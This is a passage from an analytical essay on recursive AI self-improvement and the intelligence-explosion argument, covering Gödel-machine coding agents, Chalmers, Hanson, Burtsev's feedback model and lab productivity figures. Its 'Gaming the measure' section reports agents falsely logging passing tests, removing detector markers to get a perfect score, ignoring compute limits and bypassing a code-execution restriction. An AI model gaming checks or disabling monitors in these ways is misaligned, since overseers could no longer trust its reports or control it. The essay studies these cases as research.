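Wang and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot between this estimate and the success of an agent's descendants. They left the branch containing the most successful descendant out of each estimate, since otherwise the estimate would have included the result it was meant to predict. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the correlation on SWE-bench is 0.51, only slightly higher than SICA's 0.44, while on Polyglot it rises to 0.87.

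They then ran all three systems from the same starting agent, with the same language models and a limit of 800 individual tests:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor time (hours) | Polyglot | Processor time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

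The Huxley-Gödel Machine came first on both benchmarks, but on SWE-bench it solved only 34 tasks to the Darwin system's 32, a difference that could easily be chance. Its saving in processor time is much larger. Some of that saving probably comes from better scheduling rather than from the new measure, because the system starts a new job whenever a processor is free and can stop testing an agent that does badly. The Darwin system puts every new agent through a set of tests, even if the agent fails the first nine.

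A longer run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite. On the 207 Lite problems that aren't in Verified, it scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. The best agent designed by people, using the same language model, scored 39.6%, or about one problem fewer. The paper's claim of "human-level" performance is therefore fair if it means that the system designed an agent about as well as human engineers had, but it doesn't mean that the agent programs as well as a person.

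The language model's weights stayed fixed here too, and so did the search procedure and the benchmark. The descendant-based measure improved the self-improvement process, but people invented it and the system could not have changed it.

### Successors in 2026

Later systems make more of these fixed parts editable. The Darwin system assumes that solving the test tasks and modifying oneself require the same skills. This is plausible for coding problems, but there is no reason to expect an agent that gets better at translating poetry to get better at rewriting its own code. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this problem with a "hyperagent", a single program containing a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies agents. The meta agent can rewrite both parts, including the procedure it uses to make changes. *Hyperagents* claims that such systems can in principle improve themselves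 at any computable task.

This removes an obstacle but does not supply a new measure. If a change improves the meta agent but leaves the task agent unchanged, the program's task score stays the same. The benefit shows up only in the scores of its descendants, as with the design X, which could do no tasks itself but led to Z. The more of the improvement process a system can edit, the less we can learn about the edits from its immediate task score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the related challenge of keeping more open-ended systems from degenerating as they change.

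Other projects differ in what they change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds and revises its own tools while working on a software problem. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share their experience, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) evolves coding agents by comparison. Dream-RSI reverses the Darwin system's approach by leaving the coding agent unchanged and using simulations based on past discoveries to improve the policy for exploring possible solutions.

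Dream-RSI is one of the examples in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), which identifies a limit on systems with fixed resources. If the language model, stored code and test feedback stay the same, and a computer can use them in a well-defined way, a single unchanging program could simulate everything the system does, including its changes to its own method of improvement. Self-modification could still save a great deal of time, but it couldn't solve a problem that no unchanging program with those resources could solve. This limit is weak in practice because an unchanging program might take far too long.

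The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes the standard itself by developing the evaluators along with the agents, but it controls when the evaluators change so that the agents have a stable target between changes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang mention it in their review as an exception to the usual reliance on fixed tests. They find that nearly all current systems belong to Yampolskiy's "weak" category and that no deployed system has convincingly reached the "strong" one. The Darwin system is arguably a borderline case, because modifying itself made its later improvements more successful, but it still depended on a benchmark and a search procedure that people had designed.

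### Gaming the measure

Lenat reported an early case of gaming in EURISKO, which rated heuristics by the discoveries they had contributed to. One heuristic earned a very high rating by listing itself as a contributor to discoveries that other heuristics had made. The discoveries were real, but the rating no longer showed which heuristics had been useful.

The Self-Taught Optimizer ran into similar problems. One version of a program returned its answers in an unexpected format, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of more than 1,000%. That error was obvious, but one that raised the score from 61% to 70% might have gone unnoticed. Zelikman and colleagues also limited how many times an improver could consult the language model. When they didn't strictly enforce the limits, improvers that ignored them did better and so were more likely to be selected. In a separate check of 10,000 improvements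 proposed by GPT-4, 42 appeared to bypass a safety restriction on running code. With an explicit warning against this, the number was 46, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company where several of the researchers worked, reports that in some cases an agent falsely recorded that it had tested its code and the code had passed, then later treated the record as genuine. Sakana AI counts this as reward hacking, but the false record could mislead only the agent, because the benchmark ran its own tests.

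The other problem fits the term better. The researchers created a score for how well agents avoided such false records and asked the system to improve it. Their detector relied on special markers in the agent's output. Some modified agents solved the problem, but others removed the markers, which the instructions had forbidden. One got a perfect score because the detector could no longer detect any false records. The researchers discovered this in the archive, which records every change.

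A process that keeps the changes with the highest scores will keep one that disables the detector, just as it keeps a better editing tool, because both raise the score. Gaming therefore doesn't require any intention, although The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the system had removed the markers "deliberately".

In all these cases the program could change something that its score depended on. Zhang, Hu and their colleagues suggest exploring precautions, including a part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest but that the system can't modify. That would make tampering harder, but one more part would have to stay fixed.

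Even with a protected scorer, an agent can become good at one benchmark and little else. When the researchers ran the Darwin system only on Python exercises, the resulting agent was slightly better at Python than one developed on all the languages, but somewhat worse at the others. It was still much better than the first agent at both Python and the other languages. SWE-bench problems have also been public long enough that language models may have seen some of them in training, so Wang and colleagues tested their agent on SWE-bench-Live, which has more recent problems. Using a newer language model, the agent solved 27.0% of them, compared with 24.7% for the previous best entry.

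## Does the case for an intelligence explosion need a definition of intelligence?

I. J. Good expected machines to surpass people at every intellectual activity, which is far more than a coding agent achieves by raising its score on a benchmark. If "intelligence" has no single definition, it's unclear what would increase in an intelligence explosion. The idea may depend on a confused term, or it may be possible to state it without the term and lose little.

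### A grand theory of betterness

The economist Robin Hanson, who had taken part in the 1998 debate, came to distrust the word "intelligence". In *The Betterness Explosion*, Hanson (2011) imagines someone discovering a grand unified theory of betterness. She uses it to improve her health, work habits and looks, and then to improve the theory itself. After a few rounds of this, she runs better companies, wins elections or raises a better army. Soon she rules the world, so it matters a great deal in this scenario that she is a nice person.

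Nobody worries that someone will discover a general theory of how to make things better, because nobody expects such a theory. "Better" is mostly a word for what people want, and Hanson saw no reason why it should correspond to something in the world that we can make powerful discoveries about. He thought nearly the same was true of "intelligence". People call a machine or a company intelligent when it has many abilities that help with its tasks, so making it smarter means improving many abilities, and there is usually no quick way to do that. He allowed an exception for cases where one thing is suppressing many abilities. If a drug has dulled someone's mind, for example, stopping the drug improves them all together.

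Hanson wanted clearer signs that a general theory of intelligence exists before he took the fear of an explosion seriously, though he didn't claim that an explosion was impossible. The scenario he criticized was also fairly specific. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a later passage in which he describes a "local" explosion, where a single AI and a small team start with tiny resources and find one big innovation in software architecture.

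A commenter under Hanson's post called the comparison a straw man. The commenter argued that better tea, better cars and better planets have no mechanism in common, so no single change could improve them all, whereas intelligent behaviour might have shared mechanisms, and improving those would improve many kinds of thinking. Hanson replied that there can be theories of betterness too, but that they are unlikely to add great power. Another commenter suggested that inductive inference, the ability to learn general patterns from particular cases, is a large part of being better at anything. Induction already has a strong mathematical theory, though the commenter admitted that it doesn't show how to build the machine.

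The first commenter's logic is stronger. A word can cover many abilities that have a common cause, just as "health" covers the state of every organ and clean water still improves much of it. But it takes evidence to show that thinking is like this, and the evidence is mixed. Han and colleagues found that disrupting the neurons that matter most for one domain did little harm in others, which fits Hanson's picture. But bigger training runs have improved many abilities together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score and rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles. This improvement is broad and doesn't come from removing a drug, but each gain takes twice as much compute as the last, so it isn't the quick kind that Hanson doubted.

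A third commenter made a stronger objection to his argument, pointing out that nobody needs a theory. Someone could add neurons to a brain running on a computer, see whether it runs mazes better, and keep the change if it does. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves its code in much the same way. The lack of a general theory therefore rules out an explosion that begins with a theory, but not one that begins with trial and error. Trial and error does need a test, and running mazes tests only skill at mazes.

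### An explosion without intelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers had shown in 2010 how to make the argument without assuming that there is such a thing as intelligence. He replaced it with cognitive capacities, specific abilities on which one can compare systems, such as programming. His version needs three things:

1. There is a self-amplifying capacity, G. If one system has more G than another, it is better by at least the same proportion at creating systems with G.
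2. People can create a system that has more G than they do.
3. G brings with it some capacity H that people care about, so that a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H.

If these hold and nothing intervenes, G explodes and H explodes with it.

Suppose G is programming ability, people score 100, and the best machine they can build scores 110. That machine is 10% better than people, so the best machine it can build must be at least 10% better than the best people can build, which means a score of at least 121. The next scores about 133, and the 49th scores more than 100 times the human score. H might be skill at some kind of reasoning. Chalmers requires only that any level of H can be reached by raising G enough, so H may grow much more slowly than G. If H were the base-10 logarithm of G, the same 49 machines would raise H only from 2 to about 4.

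This version isn't circular, because it separates G, which programming tests can measure, from the ability to create systems with G, which Chalmers writes as G′. The first requirement is that the two rise together. Chalmers treats this connection as an empirical claim that could be false, whereas in the circularity objection the two are the same by definition. Wang and colleagues' weak correlations between coding agents' scores and the success of their descendants are a first rough measurement of a connection like this one, and they are far from showing strict proportion.

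Chalmers also saw that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. On a logarithmic scale, the programming scores of 100, 110 and 121 become 2, 2.041 and 2.083. Each machine now improves on the last by the same amount, so the proportional gains shrink, although the machines are the same. Chalmers proposed using scales that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence, but this makes the argument rely on the idea of intelligence again. A scale with natural units, such as time or money saved, would be safer.

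The premises don't mention time either. If each machine takes a year to build the next, building all 49 takes about half a century. In his original argument about intelligence, Chalmers suggested that the steps would get faster because the machines would run on hardware much faster than brains.

Chalmers weakened the requirements in several ways. They need to hold only for some type of system that can keep producing better systems of the same type, not for all possible minds, and only for enough generations to get far beyond people. G also need not bring H with it directly, as long as it brings the ability to create systems that have H. His example is happiness. A brilliant designer may be no happier than anyone else, but might be better at designing happy systems.

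Chalmers grouped the possible obstacles into three kinds. *Structural* obstacles mean that no capacity amplifies itself for long, for example because each gain is only half the size of the last, as in the toy model of Yudkowsky's feedback loop. *Correlation* obstacles mean that some capacity grows explosively but no interesting capacity grows with it, as when programming skill improves but skill at making peace doesn't. *Manifestation* obstacles mean that the capacity exists but goes unused, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, or a decision by people or AIs not to build the next system. He thought a lack of motivation was the most likely obstacle.

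Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions without enough support, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism. I think these assumptions are the right target for criticism. When the argument is stated in terms of specific capacities, the lack of a definition of intelligence matters little, but the claim that each gain leads to a proportional further gain still needs evidence.

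### McDermott's objection

Chalmers's argument that people can get from human-level AI to something more capable relies on what he called an extendible method, a way of making AI that can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers expected programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to qualify.

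The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied in 2012 that no extendible method exists if P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP is the widely believed conjecture that for some problems, solutions are quick to check but no quick method always finds them. "Quick" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Trying every combination isn't quick. Sixty yes-or-no choices give about a billion billion combinations, and a machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more choices in the same time.

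McDermott's definition of an extendible method requires the program, at each step of improvement, to solve in polynomial time every solvable problem of a certain size in one of these hard classes, a size that depends on the step. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon answered that an intelligence explosion needs only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people, who can't solve all those problems quickly either. A haulage firm, for instance, wants short routes for its lorries and doesn't care whether they are provably the shortest.

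Their answer shows that the objection doesn't prove an intelligence explosion impossible, but the difficulty of the search could still slow one down. If finding better AI designs resembles trying combinations of choices, huge gains in speed will produce only small gains in design, as Finney suspected in 1998. The conjecture doesn't establish how closely AI research resembles such a search. To find out, one has to measure how much each improvement in AI helps with the next.

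### Research productivity as the quantity that feeds back

Recent models of self-improvement start from that measurement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats people, laboratories, computers and AI models as one research system. Its variable *x* records how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become, at the same standard of work and the same prices. It is a weighted average, across the tasks, of the logarithm of the old cost divided by the new one. Suppose two tasks have equal weights, and AI cuts the cost of one from $100 to $25 but leaves the other at $100. Then *x* rises by half the natural logarithm of 4, or about 0.69, the same as if both costs had halved.

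Burtsev calls *x* a local coordinate for research capability, "not a universal scalar measure of intelligence". Someone still has to choose and weight the tasks. But the scale has natural units, so Chalmers's problem with logarithms doesn't arise in the same way.

In the model, *x* grows at the rate

*r* · *f*(*x*) · e^Φ.

Here *r* is the baseline productivity of research, which depends on things like money and researchers' effort. The function *f*(*x*) falls as the easier discoveries run out. Φ is the boost that research gets from AI, and it depends on how capable AI was some time earlier, because a new idea takes time to reach a finished system. Three further quantities determine whether improvements feed on themselves:

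- *a*, the recursive gain, is how strongly a rise in *x* would boost later research if nothing got in the way.
- χ (chi), the operational closure, is the fraction of that boost that survives testing, training and deployment.
- σ (sigma), the hardening of the frontier, is how quickly research gets harder as *x* rises.

Burtsev combines them in a reproduction number, *R* = χ*a*/σ. When *R* is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and when it is below 1, the effects fade. Suppose *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2. If *x* rises by 0.01, this raises research productivity by about 1.5%, but harder problems lower it by 2%, so *R* is 0.75. If better testing and integration raised χ to 0.8, the gain would be 2.4% and *R* would be 1.2, although the AI would be no more capable.

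The baseline *r* doesn't appear in *R*, so more money and researchers can make AI progress very fast without making it self-amplifying. A self-amplifying process can also look ordinary at first. A steep line on a benchmark chart is therefore weak evidence either way. The delay between an improvement and its return also limits how fast a lead can grow. If *R* is 1.2 and the delay is half a year, a small lead can grow by at most 20% every half-year, however much research goes on.

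Several laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none crosses it alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and a further 0.4 from the other's. Improvements would fade in either laboratory alone, but when both improve, each gets 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times as much improvement in the next round. This gives some support to Hall's view that self-improvement takes a community, and it seems rather different from the lone machine that Hanson doubted.

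Burtsev then ran scenarios that differ only in *a*. He set the scale so that research without feedback reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 24 years, which roughly matches expert surveys, and placed artificial superintelligence (ASI) further along the same scale.

| Recursive gain *a* | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
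| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

With *a* at 0.5, *R* never reaches 1, but ASI still arrives about 22 years sooner than without feedback. With *a* at 3, *R* rises above 1 for a while, then falls back below 1 before AGI. In every scenario *R* eventually falls towards zero, because Burtsev assumes that research within one paradigm gets harder without limit as it approaches a ceiling. A new kind of architecture could raise the ceiling and start another period of amplification.

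He makes clear that these are illustrations, since no one has measured *a*, χ or σ. Changing *a* alone shortens the gap between AGI and ASI from 53 years to half a year. The thresholds also bring back some of what the variable left out. He says AGI can mean broad competence over a set of economically or scientifically relevant tasks. Placing it on a scale of research capability assumes that broad competence rises with research skill, which is Chalmers's third requirement.

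### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar threshold from economics and try to quantify it. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs, and they avoid arguing over the phrase "recursive self-improvement". They argue that even fully automated research might slow down if ideas become harder to find or some input runs short. This is a reply to Good, who wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

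Their basic quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model to a given level takes half as much computing power. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. They measure each effect by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in the other. The strength of the loop is the product of the two elasticities. If 1% more efficiency gave 2% more capability, and 1% more capability gave 0.3% more discoveries, the strength would be 0.6.

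After some rearrangement, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- *The return to research.* They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They take both to triple each year, so the result is 1.
- *The response of capability to efficiency.* From data on many models, they estimate this at about 6.5 ECI points for each unit of log efficiency.
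- *The response of research to capability.* This is how much research effort increases, in proportion, for each extra ECI point, and there is almost no direct evidence about it.

The third number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive. The condition for accelerating efficiency does not depend on the scale chosen for capability, because stretching the scale would shrink one number and enlarge the other, leaving their product the same. Chalmers's rescaling problem does not apply to this condition.

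Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the missing number by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time hadn't shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required around a tenfold gain.

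They think fourfold is very likely too high, and a faster engineer doesn't speed up research by as much, because research needs more than labour. For both reasons, the true figure is below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect has been growing, so the latest models may contribute more per point.

The result also depends heavily on the return to research. They assume that efficiency triples each year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold growth when all parts of AI development are counted. With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. But research effort has probably been growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. I wouldn't put much weight on a calculation whose answer can change with one plausible substitution, though it does show which quantities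 researchers ought to measure.

Even a real acceleration may be short. AI may improve only some of the algorithms that training depends on, and the others then limit the total gain, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect the largest gains where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture.

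Other loops may keep progress going. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more computing power and data. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes loops through software, chip technology and chip production. An explosion could come from the software loop alone, from the software and chip technology loops together, or from all three.

### What the laboratories measure

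AI companies publish several figures on how much their models contribute to research. These are the main ones that Cunningham and colleagues collect:

| Company | Quantity | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Productivity gain from using Claude | About 4 times | Staff members' own estimates |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | A count of lines |
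| Anthropic | AI research decisions in which the model beat human researchers | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for models from 2025 | The company's own comparison |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute spent on internal coding by AI | 100 times larger after six months | A measure of computing power |

The model depends on how much research effort one more point of capability adds, and none of these figures measures that. Staff members can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI lowered the productivity of experienced software developers. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's figure.

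Counting lines of code doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, but an engineer can merge eight times as many lines without making eight times as much progress. OpenAI's figure measures the resources used in research, not the results. Since a share can't exceed 100%, OpenAI's must have started at 1% or less, and large multiples are easier to reach from a small base. Still, companies don't usually devote scarce computing power to something useless, so the growth is some evidence that OpenAI's researchers find the models valuable.

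Tests of AI research skill also give uneven results. According to the companies' reports on their models, AI generally beats people who are given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but it rarely succeeds at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to run randomized trials and publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI.

Forecasters now also frame their predictions in terms of research. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor autonomously. Checking that prediction doesn't require a definition of intelligence. But it isn't a prediction of an explosion, because an AI might take as long as people do to build its successor.

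### Which dangers need general ability

Research skill and general ability also pose separate dangers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. The condition for accelerating algorithmic progress includes only narrow capabilities. In principle, AI research could therefore speed up enormously while AI remained mediocre at running a business or treating patients.

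Some risks require only that models improve much faster. Developers and governments would have less time to put safeguards in place, and a laboratory with a slight technical lead could end up far ahead of its rivals. Its advantage might at first be confined to software, mathematics and other fields where results are easy to check, but an AI with superhuman skill at writing software would presumably also be good at breaking into other people's computer systems.

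Others need research skill in more fields. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers AI that accelerates research in general and fits a century of technological progress into a few years. It lists new weapons of mass destruction among the dangers. Designing such a weapon takes skill in the relevant science, which an AI that can only improve training algorithms lacks, but it doesn't take charm or political judgement. AI-enabled autocracy, also on the list, requires a wider range of abilities, because a ruler who wants to manage without soldiers and officials needs AI that can do their many different jobs.

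The scenario in which AI takes over by itself requires the most capable AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon imagined machines that surpass people in manufacturing, gathering resources, scientific discovery, social charisma and strategy. Their fear depends on machines having many abilities, but not on a single quantity that underlies them all. In a reply reprinted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"*, Hanson went further and argued that intelligence hardly matters to their worry. In his view, the worry is that our descendants may have more power than we do and different values, and it makes little difference whether that power comes from intelligence or brute strength. He saw this as an old conflict between generations that faster change makes sharper.

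Readers of the reprint objected that human generations disagree about far smaller things than whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computers. This is a good reason to doubt Hanson's comparison with ordinary children, but it doesn't affect his other point, that one can describe the danger in terms of power and values without ranking minds by intelligence.

Whether an AI that excels at AI research would acquire the other abilities is an open question. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, partly because the broad ones may depend on data that better algorithms can't replace. But they also describe how narrow acceleration could lead to broad acceleration. A narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from very few examples, and that method could work in fields the system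 had never studied.

Chalmers's weaker requirement supports the same conclusion, since an AI researcher with no talent for negotiation might still build a good negotiator. But it would need a way to tell good negotiators from bad ones, and it might have to wait months to see whether each agreement held.
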